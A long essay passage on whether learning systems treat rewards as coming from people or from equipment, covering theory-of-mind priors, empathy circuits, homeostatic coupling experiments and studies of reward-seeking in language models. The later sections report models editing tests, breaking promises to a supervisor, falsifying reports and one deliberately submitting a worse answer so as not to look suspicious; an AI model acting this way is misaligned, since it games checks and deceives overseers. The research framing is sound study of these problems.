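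A learner might also mistake its own actions for someone else's. *Linking Agent Detection of Invisible Presences to the Self* describes evidence that people can feel an invisible presence when they misperceive signals from their own bodies. Similarly, an assistant with no record of editing the file might mistake a 9 it entered itself for someone else's praise.

People look for an agent more readily when something goes wrong. *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (Morewedge, 2009) tested this with a game in which a partner proposes how to divide money. Participants were more likely to believe that the partner was human rather than a computer when the offer was unusually bad than when it was unusually good, even if a human partner had nothing to gain. In gambling experiments, participants were more likely to think that another, impartial participant had influenced the result when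 they lost than when they won. In Carnegie Mellon University's *When Bad Things Happen*, Morewedge gives the example of people who think their computer is out to get them when it deletes an important file, but rarely credit it with kindness when they find a file easily.

This asymmetry could seriously mislead the assistant if it learned to reason the same way. Suppose the dust sensor jams at 2 on damp days and at 9 on dry ones. The assistant would search for whatever had upset somebody on the damp days but accept the 9s without looking for an explanation. By spring, it might have a long list of things it wrongly believes Ana hates, including open curtains and the sound of the kettle.

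People can also think too badly of a real agent's motives. *The Worst-Motive Fallacy* describes an experiment in which 323 participants read short stories and predicted what the characters would do. They expected the characters to act on their worst motives and to behave worse than the participants themselves would choose to.

Efferson and colleagues mention outbreaks of paranoia in which people accused others of impossible thefts, and they model how unfounded beliefs like these can grow. In their model, a learner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule but sometimes misreads the evidence without knowing it. Suppose the assistant looks for clues to whether the secret inspector exists, and assumes that each clue is right 60 per cent of the time. A clue that seems to point to an inspector multiplies the odds by 1.5, and one that seems to point away divides them by 1.5. Since there is no inspector,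 about 40 clues in 100 should point to one. If the assistant misreads 20 of the other 60 as pointing to one too, it counts 60 clues for the inspector and 40 against, so the odds rise about 3300-fold and would keep rising with further clues.

If the clues were right 90 per cent of the time and the assistant misread 10 in 100, it would count 20 clues for an inspector and 80 against, and would correctly stop believing in one. Efferson and colleagues likewise find that beliefs often move in the right direction unless the bias is strong. A weak theory-of-mind prior combined with good evidence is therefore fairly safe. The danger is a strong bias that also affects how the assistant reads each new clue, so that it takes an inspector's absence as a sign that one is hiding.

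### Serving somebody who isn't there

The assistant can use the error-cost threshold to decide when to act as if somebody is present. Suppose Ana is away for a month, but numbers keep arriving in the file. The assistant thinks there is a 5 per cent chance they come from a guest who shares her allergy. It can keep the bedroom free of dust, which costs little. It can also heat the whole house, which costs a lot and would make the guest only slightly more comfortable.

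Now add a prior that multiplies the odds of a person by 100. The probability of a guest rises from 0.05 to 0.84, and the assistant's decisions change:

| Action | Cost if nobody is there | Cost of not doing it if somebody is | Threshold | Decision at 0.05 | Decision at 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust the bedroom | 1 | 39 | 0.025 | do it | do it |
| Heat the whole house | 20 | 5 | 0.8 | don't | do it |

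The prior doesn't affect the dusting, because the assistant already had good reason to dust at a probability of 0.05. But it makes the assistant heat an empty house. At the true probability of 0.05, turning the heating on has an expected loss of 19, compared with 0.25 for leaving it off. A biased belief affects every decision that depends on it, including those where a false alarm is worse than a miss.

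But accurate probabilities aren't enough, because the threshold falls toward zero as the harm from a miss grows. Suppose Ana's niece leaves behind a doll with a recorded voice that complains of the cold. The assistant puts the chance that the doll has feelings at only one in a million. If it also counts the doll's suffering as ten million times worse than an hour of wasted heating, the threshold is about one in ten million, which is lower than its estimate, so it should turn up the heating.

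Maij and colleagues note that error management theory builds on the logic of Pascal's wager, which says people should live as if God exists because the penalty for wrongly denying it would be so great. A familiar objection is that some other god might punish believers. Likewise, for all the assistant knows, a doll with feelings might hate the heat. A manufacturer chose the doll's words, so they are no evidence of what it feels, and the possible benefits and harms of heating the room cancel out. Ana's sneezing, by contrast, is good evidence that she feels something and of what would help. So before the assistant weighs a possible mind's feelings, it should check whether it has any evidence of what they are.

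### Scores that nobody gave

In much of the current training of language models, no person gives the individual scores. Developers often use automatic checks for mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a stored one or run tests on code. Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts lists of numbers. A program runs the function on ten lists and returns 1 if all ten come out in order, and 0 otherwise. Nobody reads the code, feels better because of it, or forms an opinion of it.

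So the experience explanation and the judgement explanation are both false for that score. A model with a strong bias toward them might respond to a 0 by writing friendlier comments in the code, when its mistake was typing "less than" instead of "greater than". It would learn more slowly than a model that treated the check as a device, and it might learn habits that have nothing to do with sorting.

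One reply is that somebody wrote the check for a reason. Considering that reason helps most when the check fails to capture it. The model could earn a 1 by memorising the right answers for the ten lists, without sorting anything. Inferring the writer's goal would show that they wanted a function that works on any list. The writer would probably also fix the check after noticing the trick, so the writer and the check together might count as an agent, like the thermostat and its manufacturer.

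However, the author's reason doesn't help to predict the score. Once the model knows what it wrote and how the check works, the author's wishes add nothing:

*P*(score | code, check, author's wishes) = *P*(score | code, check).

The memorised answers earn a 1 even if the author would dislike them, so a model whose only goal is to predict or collect scores can ignore the author. The reply works only for a model that already treats the score as evidence of what somebody wants, as Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning does. It supports a bias about the score's purpose, but not one about what it actually measures.

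The person behind a check may also be too remote to be much of a guide. Programs can generate thousands of checks at a time, and another language model may write them. Somebody decided to do this, but perhaps only because they wanted a model that was better at mathematics. They may have had no view about a particular problem, and knowing how they felt would do little to help the model solve it. Such a person lends almost no support to the experience explanation and slightly more to the judgement explanation, since they did judge that checks of this kind would be useful.

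Taken too far, the reply would also apply to everything in Ana's house, because somebody designed the screen, the file format and the doll's voice for a reason. If that were enough to count as a mind behind the reward, the bias would no longer favour Ana over the equipment. The bias has to favour the person whose purposes the reward is meant to serve, rather than whoever designed the screen.

A learner could instead vary its expectations with the setting. It might start with a probability of 0.9 that a person is responsible for each score in Ana's house, and 0.01 in a programming exercise. It would then need to recognise which setting it was in. If it mistook a programming exercise for a conversation, it would waste effort trying to please a person who wasn't there. It would also have little reason to consider why Ana was sneezing if it mistook her ratings for an automatic check.

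## Ways to build the bias into a learning system

A designer who wants Ana's assistant to care about her could change how it interprets her ratings, as the theory-of-mind prior would, or add a reward that it receives whenever it believes she is comfortable. The added reward gives the assistant a reason to look after Ana even if it still thinks her ratings are only numbers in a file.

| What the designer builds | What it changes |
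|---|---|
| A prior over hypotheses about the reward | How the assistant explains Ana's ratings |
| A network that can predict ratings only through a model of Ana | How the assistant explains Ana's ratings |
| Social drives like those in the human brain | Ana's feelings become rewarding or unpleasant in themselves |
| A crude detector that finds the learned concept of her feelings | Her feelings become rewarding, though the concept could also help to explain ratings |
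| A reward model that generalises from the assistant's own states to hers | Her feelings become rewarding |
| A link between her distress and the assistant's own | Her distress becomes unpleasant |

Nearly all of these designs face the same practical difficulty. The assistant learns its own model of the world, and nobody labels the part that represents how Ana feels.

### A prior over what the ratings mean

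The most direct method suits a learner that plans with an explicit model of the world. Its designers list hypotheses about the reward and give higher prior probability to those that explain it through Ana's experiences. The learner then updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule. How much higher the prior needs to be depends on how the assistant interprets its own edits to the file, as the earlier calculations showed.

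The value reinforcement learning of Everitt and Hutter comes closest to a tested version, and they suggest a way to obtain part of the prior from the learner itself. A learner of this kind already predicts its rewards. Designers can look up those predictions for a few states in which they know that the channel is healthy, and work backwards to the utility functions. For each trusted state *s* and possible reward *r*,

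*B*(*r* | *s*) = Σ *C*(*u*) × *C*(*r* | *s*, *u*).

The left side is the learner's prediction. *C*(*r* | *s*, *u*) is 1 if the utility function *u* gives state *s* the value *r*, and 0 otherwise, so the only unknowns are the probabilities *C*(*u*). Suppose an engineer has checked the file on a day when the bedroom is freshly vacuumed, and the assistant expects a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2. If the only candidates are that Ana likes the room vacuumed and that she likes it left alone, their probabilities must be 0.8 and 0.2.

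With more candidates, several may give the same value in one state, so the designers need more trusted states. They need at least as many as the number of candidates divided by the number of possible rewards. Everitt and Hutter's toy problem had ten candidates and seven possible rewards, and two trusted states were enough.

These equations can't produce a preference for explanations based on people's experiences, though the paper doesn't discuss this. In a trusted state, a clean room and a high number in the file occur together, so "Ana wants a clean room" and "Ana wants a high number in the file" give the same value. The equations therefore determine only the combined probability of the two. The designers have to set the theory-of-mind prior by hand, by choosing how to divide that probability between the two hypotheses.

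Everitt and Hutter also consider starting from beliefs about the principal and adding a model of how the channel changes each reward. The agent could then aim for the inner reward, before the channel affects it. They think this would probably solve the problem directly, but they fear that the channel model is too hard to write. It would have to detect tampering from the agent's internal representation of the world, which is hard to interpret in a neural network. The prior has the same weakness, because a hypothesis such as "Ana breathes easily" has to refer to a variable in that representation, and designers would need to find that variable before they could favour it.

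Everitt and Hutter's formula scores each outcome with the beliefs about what Ana wants that the agent will hold afterwards. This avoids giving the agent a reason to prevent those beliefs from changing. An agent that always pursues its current best guess, and updates that guess with each rating, does have a reason to prevent the next update, and Everitt and Hutter warn that it might even remove its own ability to learn. Keeping the guess fixed isn't a solution, because the agent would then learn nothing.

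Language models contain no list of hypotheses to adjust, so their developers would have to shape such expectations less directly, through documents and prompts.

### Making the prediction pass through Ana

A designer could instead close off every path from the world to the predicted reward except one that runs through a person. One part of a network, the encoder *f*, would turn observations into a few numbers *z* that are meant to describe Ana's state. Another part, *g*, would predict the reward from those numbers alone:

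*z* = *f*(observations), predicted reward = *g*(*z*).

Engineers call such a narrow passage a bottleneck. Lang and Forré's method has one, because in their equations a person's feedback depends on an event only through the features she believes are present. If Ana never notices an edit to the file, that edit can't change the feedback their model predicts from her. The problems below are inferences about what would happen when training such a network.

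A variable labelled "Ana" can represent something other than Ana. Suppose that her comfort matches the number in the file on eight of ten evenings. On the ninth she praises the cleaning while sneezing, and on the tenth the copying program makes a mistake. *g* gets two predictions wrong if *z* holds her comfort, but none if *z* holds the number in the file. Because training reduces errors, it would gradually turn the variable into a copy of that number.

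It would help if the designers also required *z* to predict Ana's sneezing, which a copy of the file would get wrong on those same two evenings. If they count each sneezing error twice, the copy scores four errors and her comfort scores two. But this works only while *z* is very narrow. If *z* can hold two numbers, one can copy the file while the other tracks her comfort. This eliminates all the errors and lets *g* ignore her comfort. A realistic description of somebody's mental state needs many numbers, which leaves plenty of room for a copy of the file.

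Hiding the screen and the file from the encoder would be more direct, but *g* could still recover the reward from an accurate model of Ana's beliefs, which would include "I gave it a 9". A bottleneck made of beliefs would therefore favour the judgement explanation. To favour the experience explanation, the designers would have to restrict *z* to feelings and accept worse predictions whenever Ana was polite or mistaken.

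They would also have to decide when to stop training. If the assistant edited the file and training continued, the errors would push *z* back towards the file. Freezing the encoder would prevent this, but would also stop the assistant from learning anything new about how Ana feels. *Reward Function Design* describes the same dilemma for a learner's desires. If the desires are adjusted too much, they fit the reward so closely that the learner exploits the reward's errors, for example by forcing people to give positive feedback. If they are adjusted too little, the learner is stuck with the desires it had when the adjustment stopped. Byrnes has no neat solution, and thinks switching off learning after a set time would be too crude.

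### Drives that respond to a person

People care about one another even though nobody labels the concepts in their brains. Byrnes (2024) proposes an explanation in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and builds a model of the world from scratch, and a Steering Subsystem, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which issues rewards and contains circuits specified by the genes. The genes can't identify in advance which learned pattern will come to mean "my friend is in pain", so the brain needs some way to connect that pattern to a hard-wired reaction. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

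His solution has four steps:

1. Hard-wired detectors react to simple signs of people, such as faces, voices and ways of walking. They switch on a signal that Byrnes labels "thinking of a conspecific", meaning another member of the same species.
2. A predictor learns which thoughts tend to accompany that signal. After that, merely thinking about an absent friend can switch it on.
3. The signal briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily sensations. The part of the world model that usually represents "how I feel" then settles into whatever best fits the rest of the current thought, which is about the other person.
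4. Another predictor, which has learned only from one's own feelings, reads that part of the model. Because the person signal is on, the Steering Subsystem treats the result as the other person's feeling.

Byrnes illustrates the difference between two such predictors with a bullying boss called Zoe. One learns that I usually get stressed when she approaches, and prepares me for it. The other responds when Zoe herself seems stressed. The brain needs both, and Byrnes thinks they differ in what information they receive and when they learn.

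If we regard the other person as a friend, their apparent pleasure then becomes rewarding and their displeasure unpleasant. The effect reverses if we regard them as an enemy, and it grows with how much seems to be at stake. This circuit produces the Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward described earlier. Byrnes's account doesn't require a separate mechanism for approval, because we react most strongly to people when they look at us or speak to us, and at those moments they are usually thinking about us. An engineer copying the circuit would presumably leave out the reversal for enemies, because it rewards spite.

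Byrnes is very confident about the detectors and the learned predictors, and fairly confident about how the brain reads feelings. He calls the particular social circuits "much more new and speculative". His account is a hypothesis about brains, and nobody has yet built a machine based on it and tested whether the machine cares about people.

These drives wouldn't help the assistant explain Ana's ratings, but they could matter in the case that a bias toward mental states in general handles badly. In that case, the assistant lies about vacuuming, and Ana rewards the lie with a 9 while she sneezes. Sympathy Reward depends on how the assistant believes Ana feels, so it would count her sneezing against the lie even though she doesn't know why she is sneezing. Approval Reward could favour the lie because Ana is pleased with the assistant, unless the assistant also imagined how she would react if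 she found out.

*Reward Function Design* explains why making a reward depend on the learner's thoughts might help. Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on actions and the state of the outside world. With such a reward, a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught, and he expects a capable learner to conclude that it should avoid getting caught. A reward that depends on the learner's beliefs could in principle penalise the lie itself.

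The reward must also respond to beliefs about things out of sight. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of a spider. If seeing a spider were unpleasant but knowing one was nearby were not, people would learn to close their eyes. Byrnes argues that the brain's reward system itself generalises from seeing the spider to knowing it is there, so the unpleasantness continues. An assistant built the same way would have a reason to help Ana when it knew she was sneezing in another room.

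According to *Social drives 1*, people can still escape the unpleasantness of somebody's suffering to some extent by not thinking about them, or by coming to see them as an enemy, unimportant, less than a person, or actually fine. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why people don't always do this. His answer is partly that they enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate, which is an effect of Approval Reward, and partly that anxiety keeps drawing their attention back. An assistant with only Sympathy Reward might close Ana's door so that it no longer heard her sneezing.

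The detectors can also fire on things without feelings, such as dolls. A person who feels sympathy can give others what he would like himself, or be too ready to relieve their distress against their wishes. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually keeps people from the worst of these mistakes, but he also traces flattery, credit-seeking and hiding bad news to it. Ana's assistant could already learn these faults from her ratings.

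### Finding a concept with a crude detector

*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) approaches the grounding problem with a more general mechanism. Cannell expects any intelligent agent that grows up among others to learn what they want, since it can't predict them otherwise. Connecting that knowledge to the agent's own goals is harder, because the knowledge could be stored anywhere among billions of artificial neurons and won't exist until the agent has learned for a while.

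Cannell thinks evolution solved this by "correlation-guided proxy matching". An older part of the brain contains a crude, hard-wired version of a concept, and a newer part learns a much better version. The two tend to be active at the same time, which allows the crude circuit to become connected to the learned one. From then on, the hard-wired behaviour benefits from what the newer part learns. The connection has to form during a limited period of development, and it can go wrong if early life is unusual. Cannell's example is imprinting, in which a young bird may attach itself to the wrong creature if that creature is nearby during this period.

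Suppose Ana's assistant has a simple detector for sneezes. Over 100 evenings, she is uncomfortable on 30. The detector fires on 24 of those and, because of coughs and slamming doors, on 7 of the other 70. A learned pattern that represented her discomfort perfectly would agree with the detector on 87 evenings. If Ana's rating reflects her comfort nine times out of ten, and its errors are independent of the detector's, a pattern that represents a low number on the screen would agree with the detector on about 80 evenings. The matching procedure would therefore correctly choose the pattern that represents her discomfort.

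The margin comes entirely from evenings when her rating didn't reflect how she felt. If she always rated according to her comfort, both patterns would agree with the detector 87 times, and the procedure would have no basis for choosing between them. So the designers would need to create some mismatches during training, perhaps by sometimes showing a random number on the screen.

Byrnes asked Cannell how to compute such a detector, and whether someone could write the code today and try it on people around town. Cannell suggested two approaches. Engineers could have the detector use the same signals that people use to read one another, such as facial expressions, gaze, tone of voice and pupil size. Or they could let agents learn in a simulated world, use interpretability tools (methods for working out what parts of a network represent) to find the circuits that track other agents' goals, and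 install a trimmed copy of those circuits as the detector in the next agent. Evolution could not have used the second approach because it cannot transfer a learned circuit from one brain to another.

Before engineers can copy a circuit, someone has to identify the right one, and the crude detector was supposed to make that unnecessary. Copying may still be an improvement, because engineers would need to identify the circuit only once and could take their time. But a circuit that tracked the goals of simulated villagers might track Ana's poorly.

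Cannell wants to use the matched concept as a goal. A weighted average of the goals the agent attributes to others would replace its own objective. The agent would then find it rewarding when those goals are satisfied, but this doesn't settle how it should interpret a rating. Until the agent understands others well enough, something else must drive its learning. Cannell suggests empowerment, roughly the ability to influence what happens next, and admits that switching from this selfish drive to an altruistic one could be tricky. If the switch failed, a capable agent would still seek power.

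Cannell proposes looking for such failures in simulated worlds whose inhabitants don't know they are being tested. In one scenario, the agent that wins control of its world must choose between keeping its power and giving its life to bring all the others back to life. The essay is a design sketch and reports no such test.

The same matching procedure could also be used for the theory-of-mind prior, though Cannell doesn't suggest this. Engineers could route the prediction of Ana's ratings through whichever learned pattern the sneeze detector had found. That would tie the bottleneck's variable to something outside the reward channel.

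### Empathy as a by-product of generalisation

Beren Millidge doubts that empathy needs a special circuit. In Conjecture's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), he notes that no animal can experience every possible situation. The brain therefore needs a reward model, which learns from past situations to predict how rewarding a new one would be.

That component works on the patterns in the brain's model of the world. Millidge argues that "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" should produce similar patterns, since storing every concept twice, once for oneself and once for others, would need about twice the space and data. A reward model that has learned that one's own pain is bad will then treat someone else's pain as somewhat bad too, which is useful even though it is a mistake from a selfish point of view.

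If Millidge is right, empathy should be a matter of degree and strongest towards those most like oneself. He points out that people empathise less with more distantly related species. He also cites experiments in which rats gave up food when the lever that delivered it would shock another rat. These observations fit his theory, but they would also fit a special circuit that evolution had tuned to favour kin and companions. He describes the argument as pretty speculative.

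The theory suggests that an AI system might come to care about people without anyone designing it to, if it represented their experiences in much the same way as its own. Learning from human writing should make the two kinds of representation more similar, though running in a data centre without a body should keep them different. Millidge suggests measuring the effect in test situations, and perhaps strengthening it by editing the system's internal representations.

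Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that the mistake wouldn't last. A child who loves tofu may expect to love feta because they look alike, but only until the first bite. Similarly, I taste nothing when my friend Ahmed eats tofu, so each time my reward model predicts a reward from his meal, it has an error to learn from. If each error removes a fifth of the mistaken value, about a tenth remains after ten meals. Byrnes accepts that a small child might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get a hug, and that the concepts continue to overlap, which his own theory relies on. But he argues that lasting empathy requires some mechanism that stops the reward model from correcting itself. Millidge has agreed that something like this correction often happens, and that people lose a good deal of empathy with age and experience.

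A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that the right surroundings could prevent the correction. If a young animal gets fed when those around it are doing well, their well-being actually predicts its rewards. Byrnes answers that people readily drop what they learned in childhood once their circumstances change. For example, he started driving when he was old enough.

Ana's assistant is in the same position as the young animal. On ordinary days, high ratings follow her comfort, so a reward model that valued her comfort would have no errors to correct. Once the assistant began editing the file and receiving 9s while she sneezed, the ratings would no longer support valuing her comfort.

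It is also unclear what the assistant would generalise from, since it has never had a blocked nose. A robot vacuum's closest equivalent to a bodily need is a low battery, and researchers have built simulated agents around similar needs.

### Agents that share a partner's hunger

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) gave simulated agents an energy level to maintain and asked what would make one feed another. Their simplest task copies an experiment with capuchin monkeys. One agent, the Possessor, has food and at each step either eats it or passes it to a Partner that can't get any itself. Each agent's energy is high or low, and a high level has a 10 per cent chance of dropping at each step. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

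The Possessor's reward is the reduction in its "drive", a measure of how far its energy is from the desired level. In some versions it could observe the Partner's energy, and in others half of the Partner's drive counted as part of its own:

*D* = *D*(Possessor) + 0.5 × *D*(Partner).

Agents that only observed the Partner's energy almost never passed food, and did no better than agents that couldn't observe it. Coupled agents kept both themselves and the Partner alive. Those that couldn't observe the Partner's energy fed it whether or not it was hungry, while those that could fed it more often when it was hungry. The results were similar when agents had to fetch food along a row of five squares. In an open field, where either agent could have an accident and need feeding before it could move again, coupled agents also learned to help, but agents that only observed did not.

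These agents received the Partner's energy level directly from the simulator. In a further experiment, the same fixed rule instead converted each agent's energy into an outward "expression" of five numbers. The Possessor learned to decode its own energy from its own expression, then applied this decoder to the Partner's expression. The table gives the average number of steps the pair survived on the row of squares. Where it shows two figures, one is for a Possessor that saw the Partner's raw expression and the other is for a Possessor that received the decoded version.

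| What the Possessor did with the Partner's expression | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observed it | 356 / 342 | 368 / 295 |
| Coupled its own drive to the decoded energy | 2147 | 1628 |
| Did both | 2625 / 2812 | 1125 / 1182 |

The decoder is a variable with an anchor. Training matched its output to the agent's own energy, with no screen or file for it to copy. But as the last column shows, even a decoder with random settings, whose output had never been matched to anyone's energy, made coupled agents keep their Partners alive far longer than observation did. Yoshida and Man didn't expect this and say it needs more study. Perhaps a random network's output still changes enough with the Partner's energy to be somewhat useful. Either way, helpful behaviour doesn't prove that a variable represents what its designers intended. The method also assumes that both agents show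 their needs in the same way, which isn't true of Ana and a vacuum cleaner.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the comparison with a small controller written by hand, so that every step of its calculation is open to inspection. An agent's distress is the amount by which its energy falls short of a target. The controller adds the partner's distress to its own, multiplied by a coupling strength *λ*:

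coupled distress = own distress + *λ* × partner's distress.

It then plans ahead and chooses the actions it predicts will be best for its own internal state. The score includes no separate bonus for the partner's welfare, and the partner's death doesn't end the episode, so the agent has no hidden incentive to keep the partner alive.

In a one-step task, the agent starts with an energy of 0.55 and one item of food, and its partner starts with 0.20. If the coupling strength is below about 0.91, the agent eats the food and ends with 0.79, while its partner ends with 0.19. Above that threshold, it passes the food to its partner, and they end with 0.54 and 0.44 respectively. To feed its partner in a longer task, the agent must fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it past a hazard to the other end. It delivers the food on the ninth step with coupling, but without coupling it eats the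 food itself, whether or not it has access to the partner's state. When it delivers the food, the agent ends with 0.605 instead of 0.745, and its partner ends with 0.27 instead of 0.02.

Sanyal then damaged the coupled controller in different ways. A sham lesion, which left the coupling working, didn't affect helping. Helping disappeared in both tasks when Sanyal switched off the coupling or fed it an incorrect value for the partner's energy. The effect of the incorrect value shows that the agent needed accurate information about its partner, not just an extra number. Sanyal repeated each run with 64 random seeds and got identical results, as expected from a deterministic system.

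When the agents used little energy, coupling led the agent to help its partner in the corridor at a strength of 0.25 and continued to do so up to 1, the highest value tested. The agent didn't help within the available time at any tested strength when they used more energy.

The finding that observation alone has no effect is less informative than it sounds, because with *λ* at zero the partner's state has no way to influence the controller's score. Sanyal accepts this and claims only that observation has no effect in this controller, not that the agent feels empathy. Yoshida and Man's learned agents are better evidence, because they received the partner's energy as an input and could have learned to act on it. Training gave them no incentive to, since only their own energy affected their reward. This supports the earlier point that understanding people doesn't by itself make a system kind.

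Neither experiment included ratings, so neither shows how a learner would explain them. The agents also could not alter their own estimates of a partner's energy. An agent that could might relieve its coupled distress by making a starving partner look well fed, which is equivalent to writing a 9 into the file. The partner would then have little protection, as Sanyal's incorrect signal shows. The controller kept planning as usual, and in the corridor the partner's energy fell to 0.02.

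## What language models treat as the source of their reward

Language models learn a great deal about people from text before they receive any rewards. People in that text usually have reasons for their praise, complaints and marks, so a model may start out treating a score as a sign of what somebody wanted. The text also describes exam software and machines that crave points. Experiments suggest that reward training can make a model follow its grader, the process that scores its output, over its users and developers. It is less clear whether the model represents the grader as a person or as a piece of equipment.

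In a small example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a partly trained OpenAI model for a random odd number, but left in view a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4.

Reward-seeking means letting beliefs about what the grader rewards guide behaviour. In reward hacking, a model earns high reward in a way its designers didn't intend, whatever it believes. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes the two with examples. A program that spins a boat in circles to collect points in a video game is hacking its reward, but has no concept of reward. A model that could cheat on a programming task but holds back because a grader might notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

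### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning that belief, so reading its reasoning isn't enough to detect it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* therefore changes the belief and measures the effect on the model's behaviour.

Suppose a model reads thousands of documents saying that graders reward list comprehensions, Python's compact syntax for building lists, over step-by-step loops. If it then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues encountered this problem in early trials. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that European law favoured comprehensions, it decided that the leadership must support European law and switched to comprehensions.

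Their solution is to train two copies of the model on opposite stories. One copy learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learns the reverse. The measure is

gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second.

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader and negative for one that follows users. About 4,600 documents, such as style guides and training manuals, present each side of each story. They describe what each party rewards or prefers but not how AI models respond, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. The researchers repeated this for two other matters of taste, quotation marks and the handling of errors. They also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and between the grader and an invented European law.

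To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. It did worse with the version trained to please users on three other sets of tasks, where that version leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers think the training was too weak to overcome the original model's leaning toward the grader.

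They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, of OpenAI's o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever party they set against the grader. The gap between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed much less, so the model hadn't just become more obedient to authorities in general. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on the short Python tasks but uncertain on some of the others.

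### Promises that depend on the grader

A taste for comprehensions harms nobody, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. In the test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it can't finish its programming task without the tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

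| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The individual rates are harder to interpret than the gaps between them, because at the early checkpoint both sets of documents made the model more honest than it had been before reading them. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made the subject more salient to the model.

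Training a model to exploit its rewards also widened the gap. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded gpt-oss-120b whenever its code passed a set of tests, and the model had learned to edit the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the trained model's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a similar version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents contained nothing about editing tests, so the training seems to have taught more than how to edit them.

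If o3 began with a bias toward serving people, these results suggest that reward training weakened it relative to the model's tendency to satisfy the grader. They can't show how strong the bias was originally, because even the early checkpoint had received some reward training. The checkpoints also had no safety training, which might have changed the result, and they came from one run of one model family.

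The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on automatically checked rewards. The negative result is hard to interpret, since Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work and warn that a poor set of documents could hide real reward-seeking. Still, it is a reason to doubt Meinke's view that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking.

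Telling a model what the grader prefers would be an easier test, but models may not take the statement at face value. When the researchers tried this, one model chose what users wanted because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice, and another decided that the stated preference was a trap. Teaching the belief through documents is meant to avoid this problem, though Højmark and colleagues warn that more capable models might notice the change to their beliefs and hide their real preferences.

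### Is the grader somebody?

A grader can be a person, so the contrast between grader and user differs from the contrast between equipment and minds. In the documents, the grader is an automatic process at OpenAI and the users are programmers around the world, but in Ana's house, Ana is the grader. An assistant that lied to her to get a 9 would be reward-seeking, and would also be explaining its reward by her judgement, which is a mental state. The experiment therefore can't distinguish the judgement explanation from the file explanation.

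*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay on how reward-seeking might emerge, leaves the same question open. Its author says in the comments that a reward-seeking model might reason about what the grader wants, what will update its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or what number is in a particular place in memory. The first is close to the judgement explanation, and the last is an artifact explanation.

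Some evidence suggests that models treat a grading program as the source of their reward. Schoen, who studies scheming at Apollo Research, agrees with another commenter that the grader in models' reasoning isn't a human who claps or frowns, and adds that models search for a literal grader in programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 checkpoints looked for the grading script or opened it in up to a third of samples on some tests. But Meinke sometimes prefers the term "grader-sycophancy", because a model may be trying to please an imagined overseer without thinking about the reward used in training. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that reasons at length about what "they" would want it to think they want.

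Reward training doesn't appear to remove a model's skill at reasoning about people, but the model can use that skill to deceive them. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### What reward training makes more common

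Whether a bias toward people survives depends partly on how often it shows in the model's behaviour before reward training starts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an idea from population genetics to predict which behaviours will spread. The boost that a behaviour gets from each batch of training is

boost = *k* × *π* × *A*,

where *π* is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, *A* is how much better than average those attempts score, and *k* is a constant for the training method. After fitting *k* on a single run, the report's equations predicted gains in different parts of the reward across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between prediction and result.

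Suppose Ana's assistant thinks about her comfort in 30 per cent of its attempts, with an average advantage of 0.2, and about the file in 1 per cent, with an average advantage of 1. The boosts are 0.06*k* and 0.01*k*, so thoughts about Ana's comfort grow faster at first, even though thoughts about the file have the larger advantage. If thoughts about the file rose to 10 per cent of attempts, their boost would be 0.1*k* and they would grow faster instead. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also studies how a model's starting point affects later training, including through what it calls "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

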